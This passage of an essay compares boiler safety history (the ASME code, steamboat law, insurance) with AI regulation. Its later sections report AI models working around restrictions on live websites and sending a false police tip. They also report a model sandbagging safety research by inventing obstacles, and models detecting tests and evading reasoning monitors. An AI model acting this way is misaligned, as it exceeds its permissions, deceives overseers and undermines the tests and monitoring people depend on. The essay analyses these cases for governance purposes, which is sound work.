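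The committee took more than three years. Railroad managers wanted separate inspection rules, and in 1914 a Philadelphia boilermaker named John C. Parker accused ASME of spreading propaganda for state control of boiler design and trying to sabotage competitors. The committee brought in advisers from the railroads, the insurers, boiler users and the makers of several types of boiler, and all of them approved the final text. The introductory letter, reprinted in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), describes a compromise between the main aim of safe boilers and the wish to avoid "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". The letter also requests a permanent committee that would meet at least every two years and revise the rules as engineering advanced. Regular revision was a sensible answer to British manufacturers' complaint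 a century earlier that fixed standards would soon be out of date.

### What the code required

The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was a small book of 114 pages. Much of it deals with materials. Steelmakers had to stamp each shell plate with its tensile strength, for instance, and tube makers had to test every boiler tube under 5 inches across at 1,000 psi. The central rule sets the working pressure:

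P = TS · t · E / (R · FS)

This is the earlier formula for bursting pressure divided by the factor of safety, FS. TS and t are the strength and thickness of the plate, E is the efficiency of the lengthwise joint, and the inside radius R replaces half the diameter. For new boilers the factor was 5, the same figure the Manchester association had recommended.

To find E, an engineer calculates the load at which the joint would fail in each possible way. The plate could tear between the rivet holes, the rivets could shear, or the metal in front of them could crush. The lowest of these loads, divided by the strength of solid plate, is the efficiency, and New York State's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* still explain the method. If a single row of 11/16-inch holes has one hole every 1 5/8 inches, the metal left between them is

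(1.625 − 0.6875) / 1.625 ≈ 0.58

or 58 percent of the plate, and the joint can be no stronger than that.

Take a shell with a 30-inch radius, made of 3/8-inch steel with a strength of 55,000 psi. With a double-riveted lap seam of 70 percent efficiency, the allowed pressure is

55,000 × 0.375 × 0.70 / (30 × 5) ≈ 96 psi

A good butt-strap joint has an efficiency of about 88 percent, which raises the allowable pressure to 121 psi. It takes more metal and more work, but it lets the owner run the same plate at a quarter more pressure. An owner who needed that pressure gained both power and safety, much as we would expect from Crawford's argument.

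The formula alone would not have prevented the Grover explosion. If that boiler's steel and seam were like those in the example, its calculated bursting pressure was about 400 psi, and the formula would have allowed it to run at 80 psi. No reasonable factor of safety protects against a crack that can grow unseen until it is almost through the plate. So the code required butt-strap joints along the length of new shells more than 36 inches across and limited smaller shells with lap seams to 100 psi.

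### How a voluntary code became law

ASME had no power to enforce its code, so states gave it legal force by referring to it in their own rules. California's draft orders of 1916 made the 1914 edition "a part of these Orders", changing only the paragraphs on existing boilers. New York brought in its own boiler rules in two stages, in July 1917 and January 1918, according to the New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917). By the early 2000s, ASME reported, 49 states and every Canadian province had adopted at least parts of the code by law.

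The California draft shows how the code could be enforced. A new boiler without the ASME stamp needed a special joint inspection and a factor of safety of at least 6. In the example above, that would cut the allowed pressure from 121 psi to 101, so owners had a reason to want the stamp. They could keep an older boiler if it passed a thorough inspection, which spared them the expense of scrapping it but left many lap-seam boilers in service.

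The draft California orders also allowed the state to accept inspections by insurers if their inspectors passed a state examination and applied the state's rules. But an insurer that refused or cancelled a policy had to report the boiler's location and the reason to the California Industrial Accident Commission, which could set a lower pressure or forbid the boiler's use. This dealt with the worst gap in the British system, where an owner who lost the insurance could keep using the boiler.

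California's largest boiler manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption of the code than in the previous ten, at 30 percent lower cost, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction*. This is hard to reconcile with western boilermakers' fear that the code would ruin them and that eastern firms would take over their market, although it is only one company's experience, in a period that probably included wartime demand.

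### The effect on explosions

Just before 1911, a boiler exploded in the United States about once a day, according to Farm Collector. That is more than twice the number for 1880, although there were many more boilers by then. The National Board, an organization of state and provincial boiler inspectors, recorded 2,087 "incidents" in North America in 1996, but most were failures far short of an explosion, so injuries make a better comparison. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) gives one injury for every 27 incidents, or about 77 in 1996, compared with 555 in the United States alone in 1880.

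The improvement is large, but those figures are more than a century apart and don't show how much of it the code caused. ASME, which writes the code, calls the record of equipment built to its rules "outstanding". The historian Eugene Ferguson, in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession* (1987), knew of only one history of codes and standards that was critical rather than promotional or ceremonial.

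Several other changes also reduced the danger from boilers. Water-tube boilers held less of their water in one large shell. Power plants replaced two or three small boilers with a single big one, which cost less to inspect per unit of power. Electric motors later let many factories and mills do without their own boilers, though Fitch saw no serious effect from electricity as late as 1916. Welding eventually replaced riveted seams, which eliminated the hidden lap-seam crack. The 1914 code had allowed welded seams but credited them with much less strength than solid plate.

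Locomotives are a closer test of compulsory rules because most of their boilers were uninsured. Their explosions were frequent and costly until the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, began to control how companies designed, built and inspected the boilers. Fitch, who wrote from an insurer's point of view and had no reason to favor a regulator, saw a noticeable drop in locomotive explosions within a few years. The evidence covered only a year or two, but electrification and newer boilers could not have made much difference in that time.

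## Does the boiler precedent apply to AI?

In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress, 2023), Crawford argues that people can make AI safe as they made other technologies safe, by working on the problem. He asks readers who like technology and resent talk of AI doom to admit the risks anyway. Even if no AI ever develops goals of its own, he argues, a simple bug could cause a disaster once software runs power plants, cargo ships and financial markets. His other reason is political. People are already worried, and he expects them to choose a plan that stops development if nobody offers them one that lets it continue.

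Crawford's own plan appears in Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a 2024 exchange in the magazine Asterisk. He wants thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and policies that companies write in advance for more dangerous models. He compares METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, to Underwriters Laboratories. Future of Life Institute's *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, a July 2023 podcast, covers insurance and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) in under three minutes. In *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, Babcock asked about a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. Crawford answered that safety is mostly a job for the people building the technology, and that such a jump is well outside our ability to predict.

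He opposes any new agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, because he fears it might demand proof of safety and approve nothing, as he believes happened with nuclear power. Boiler law does not fit that fear well. From 1838 a passenger steamboat needed an inspector's certificate, and steamboat building continued. But from 1852 the inspector had a pump to test the boiler and a standard to judge it by. AI models have no comparable standard, so an agency ordered to approve only safe models might indeed approve very few.

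Boilers offer experience only with accidents, so their value as a precedent for AI depends partly on how AI is likely to fail. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested that powerful AI may fail less like a machine pursuing the wrong goal and more like an industrial accident. Writing in February, Crawford (2026) agreed that people had underrated the accidents. But he doubted that the finding would last, because AI is rapidly becoming more coherent, and a more coherent system can pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

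### Earlier comparisons with steam

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Leveson (1992) compared software that controlled dangerous machinery to the high-pressure steam engines of the early nineteenth century, because people built both before they understood them. In her view, accidents increase in such periods until science and engineering catch up. Software adds a further difficulty because its parts interact in so many ways that designers can't consider every state the system might reach.

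Legal commentary has also used the Steamboat Acts to criticize S.B. 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. On this reading, the 1838 Act failed because it didn't define "sound" boilers, and S.B. 1047 left crucial details to a state agency and a board. Congress improved the law in 1852 with specific tests and again in 1871 with central control. The Acts also came to regulate how people used the boats, including passenger numbers, and by the same reasoning AI law should cover use as well as development.

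The point about central control fits the history well, but the point about detail is only partly right. The 1871 Act left much of the detail to a board of inspectors, and most states later let ASME write their boiler rules. The 1838 Act was ineffective because it left the details to inspectors who had no test to apply.

S.B. 1047 did contain some exact numbers, which would have aged badly. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the time until it passed $100 million would be

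5 × ln(155/100) / ln(155/31) ≈ 1.4 years

after which a model of that size would no longer have been covered.

### Failures that people survive

The boiler industry survived each explosion and could learn from it, and so far the same is true of most AI failures. Anthropic reported some of these failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One version, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

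Finding a model working around a small restriction is much like finding a groove in a plate before the boiler bursts. It is the same kind of behavior that people fear from a more powerful model, so the small cases are worth studying. They are also easier to miss than a boiler explosion, which the whole street noticed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

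AI failures may also be less independent than boiler failures. Thousands of lap-seam boilers shared a bad design, but their cracks grew at different speeds, so owners could take each explosion as a warning about their own boilers. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a trick that makes one misbehave will probably work on all of them the same day. But a developer can correct every copy it runs at once, while lap-seam boilers stayed in service for years after states banned new ones. A developer loses that advantage if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

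None of this helps if the first failure is too large to recover from. Crawford accepts that point, and the boiler record contains no evidence against it.

### Failures that insurers can count

Hartford could price its policies because boilers exploded so often. In a year with 170 explosions, chance alone typically moves the count by about √170 ≈ 13, or 8 percent, so a single year's record gave a fairly good estimate of the risk. An event that has never happened gives an insurer much less to work with. If it occurs at random at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

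r ≈ 3/n

as the highest rate that still fits the record at the usual standard of confidence. Five years without an AI catastrophe would therefore rule out only rates above 0.6 a year.

BlueDot Impact's *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?* interviews the founders of Exona Labs, a startup that helps insurers price AI risks. They cite steam boiler insurance as a parallel but note that AI is developing faster. Insurers still price risks by counting past failures.

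Everyday AI failures are common enough to count. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, OpenAI confirmed that about one in ten ChatGPT-5 responses contained factual errors. Businesses want insurance against such errors, and some firms sell it. The AI Underwriting Company, whose founders appear in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, both certifies and insures AI agents, much as Hartford combined inspection with insurance. Munich Re, the reinsurer that now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. These policies could make ordinary products safer, as Hartford's did, but their claims records will provide little information about catastrophes.

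### Finding causes by experiment

The Franklin Institute learned why boilers burst by deliberately bursting them. AI seems less open to this approach because developers train a model instead of designing it and so, as Crawford wrote in The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks* (2023), understand it very poorly. An engineer could calculate a boiler's bursting pressure from its plate, seam and diameter, but a developer who can read every number inside a model still can't calculate what it will do.

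Experiments are easier on AI in one way, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one thing at a time, whereas a boiler bursts only once. OpenAI did this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), after staff saw its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, describing the work either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16 percent when it was described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

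OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, and that it was correlated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. The exact cause is still unknown. The Franklin Institute's results were also incomplete, but Congress could have used them sooner than it did. Partial knowledge of a cause can be enough to write a useful rule, provided that someone can test whether the rule works.

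### Tests that a model can recognize

The analogy is weakest on testing. Boiler inspections missed some defects, as at the Grover factory, but whether a boiler held at 165 psi did not depend on whether anyone was watching. An AI model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would otherwise, so passing the test mainly shows how the model behaves during tests.

Crawford pointed to a case of this in his February 2026 notes. Apollo Research, which tests AI for dangerous tendencies, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model remarked so often on possibly being in a test that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence either way, and declined to give a formal assessment. The problem has continued. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that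 the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The monitors OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra mostly missed that model's poor work on safety research.

Boiler history offers a reply in the behavior of the crews. An engineer could show an inspector a properly set safety valve, then weigh it down once the boat had left. Congress responded by requiring locked valves and locked pressure recorders. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models during real work and keep the records where the models can't alter them. This should help, but models are getting better at evading their monitors, whereas an engineer usually could not defeat a good lock and risked losing his license if he tried.

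### Who pays for the damage

Boiler insurers had less at stake than people who use the analogy tend to assume, at least until workers' compensation made employers liable for more. AI insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft report on AI policy for California, argued that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company has little reason to insure against harm it doesn't have to pay for.

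California has since moved away from liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing S.B. 1047, doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm and caps financial penalties at $1 million. Courts may still impose larger costs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (November 2026) reported that AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control.

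Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues that insurers have reason to write standards, fund research and run audits, because AI adoption gives them a new market and they profit from it only if they measure the risk accurately. This fairly describes Hartford. The argument is weaker for very large losses, even under strict liability, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A firm worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage faces at most a tenth of the cost. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Tech Policy Press warns that if regulators let them exclude it broadly, companies may have to carry hard-to-quantify risks themselves.

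### Auditors and incident reports

Several AI counterparts to boiler inspection are now emerging in the United States. The details below come from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Measure | Starts | Main requirements |
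|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| White House accord (voluntary, six companies) | By December 31, 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

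The position of auditors under the White House accord will be a little like that of the inspectors of 1838. The companies must hire them by the end of December, but minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31. The companies also choose their auditors, while Congress decided in 1852 that the government should pay steamboat inspectors. Insurers' inspectors also depended on the owners' money, but an insurer at least lost money when a boiler burst.

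*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers document their safety practices throughout development, not just at deployment, and show them to an independent auditor. The unintended actions that Anthropic reported are a good argument for this, since they happened during testing and internal use.

Incident reports could become a shared record of failures to learn from, as Hartford's national record of explosions was. New York's requirement applies only to critical incidents, so a company would probably not have to report something as minor as the false police tip. The National Board counts boiler failures far less serious than an explosion, which is more useful for spotting faults early. AI law also has no technical standard comparable to the ASME code. The state laws require companies to publish frameworks, but each company writes its own.

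### Whether rules can keep up

An effective federal law came 36 years after the first deadly steamboat explosion, and the rules against lap seams were also slow to arrive. Many people died because of these delays, but when the rules came, they still suited the boilers in use.

AI has changed faster. In April 2026 a model first broke through a small, weakly defended computer network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for testing. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that by December both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, faced no defenders, and had some extra access because of a setup error. But the two results came eight months apart, a third of the two years that ASME's committee could let pass between meetings.

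Chris Painter, who works on preparing for advanced AI and whom Crawford quoted in February, thinks tests of AI's abilities are falling behind. Models now score so well on question-and-answer tests that these can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, and better studies take a lot of time and money. Painter adds that if one company stops alone, it may only give the lead to a less careful competitor.

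Those who expect continuity reply that what AI can do in a laboratory is different from its effect on the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, giving institutions time to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, as well as their claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can control AI adequately without aligning its goals. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses is plausible, and steam also spread slowly. But slow adoption gives less protection against a developer's use of its own models, or against an attacker who needs only one model.

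In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, Rohit Krishnan goes further and argues that engineers make technology safe as they build it, because otherwise "nobody would use it". Boilers are a clear counterexample, since Americans kept using them through decades of frequent explosions. Owners could accept the risk partly because much of it fell on workers and neighbors.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the more moderate view that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Similarly, the risk per mile on steamboats fell before 1852, but the number of explosions kept rising because traffic grew.

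If rule-making can't speed up enough, the alternative is to slow the technology. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports on employees who asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

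Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier wanted to begin with transparency laws such as S.B. 53. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticized that approach as too gradual for the dangers he predicted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for much more, including mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

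Amodei opposes a general pause, as Crawford does, and the proposed 90-day wait is shorter than the eight months around Asilomar that Crawford offers as an example to follow. The power to block training is harder to reconcile with Crawford's objection to agencies that approve AI systems in advance. It is closer to steamboat law, which was supposed to keep a boat with a bad boiler at the dock. That law began to work once inspectors had a test that a weak boiler would fail. Ninety days may not be long enough to devise such a test for an AI model that can detect when it is being tested.
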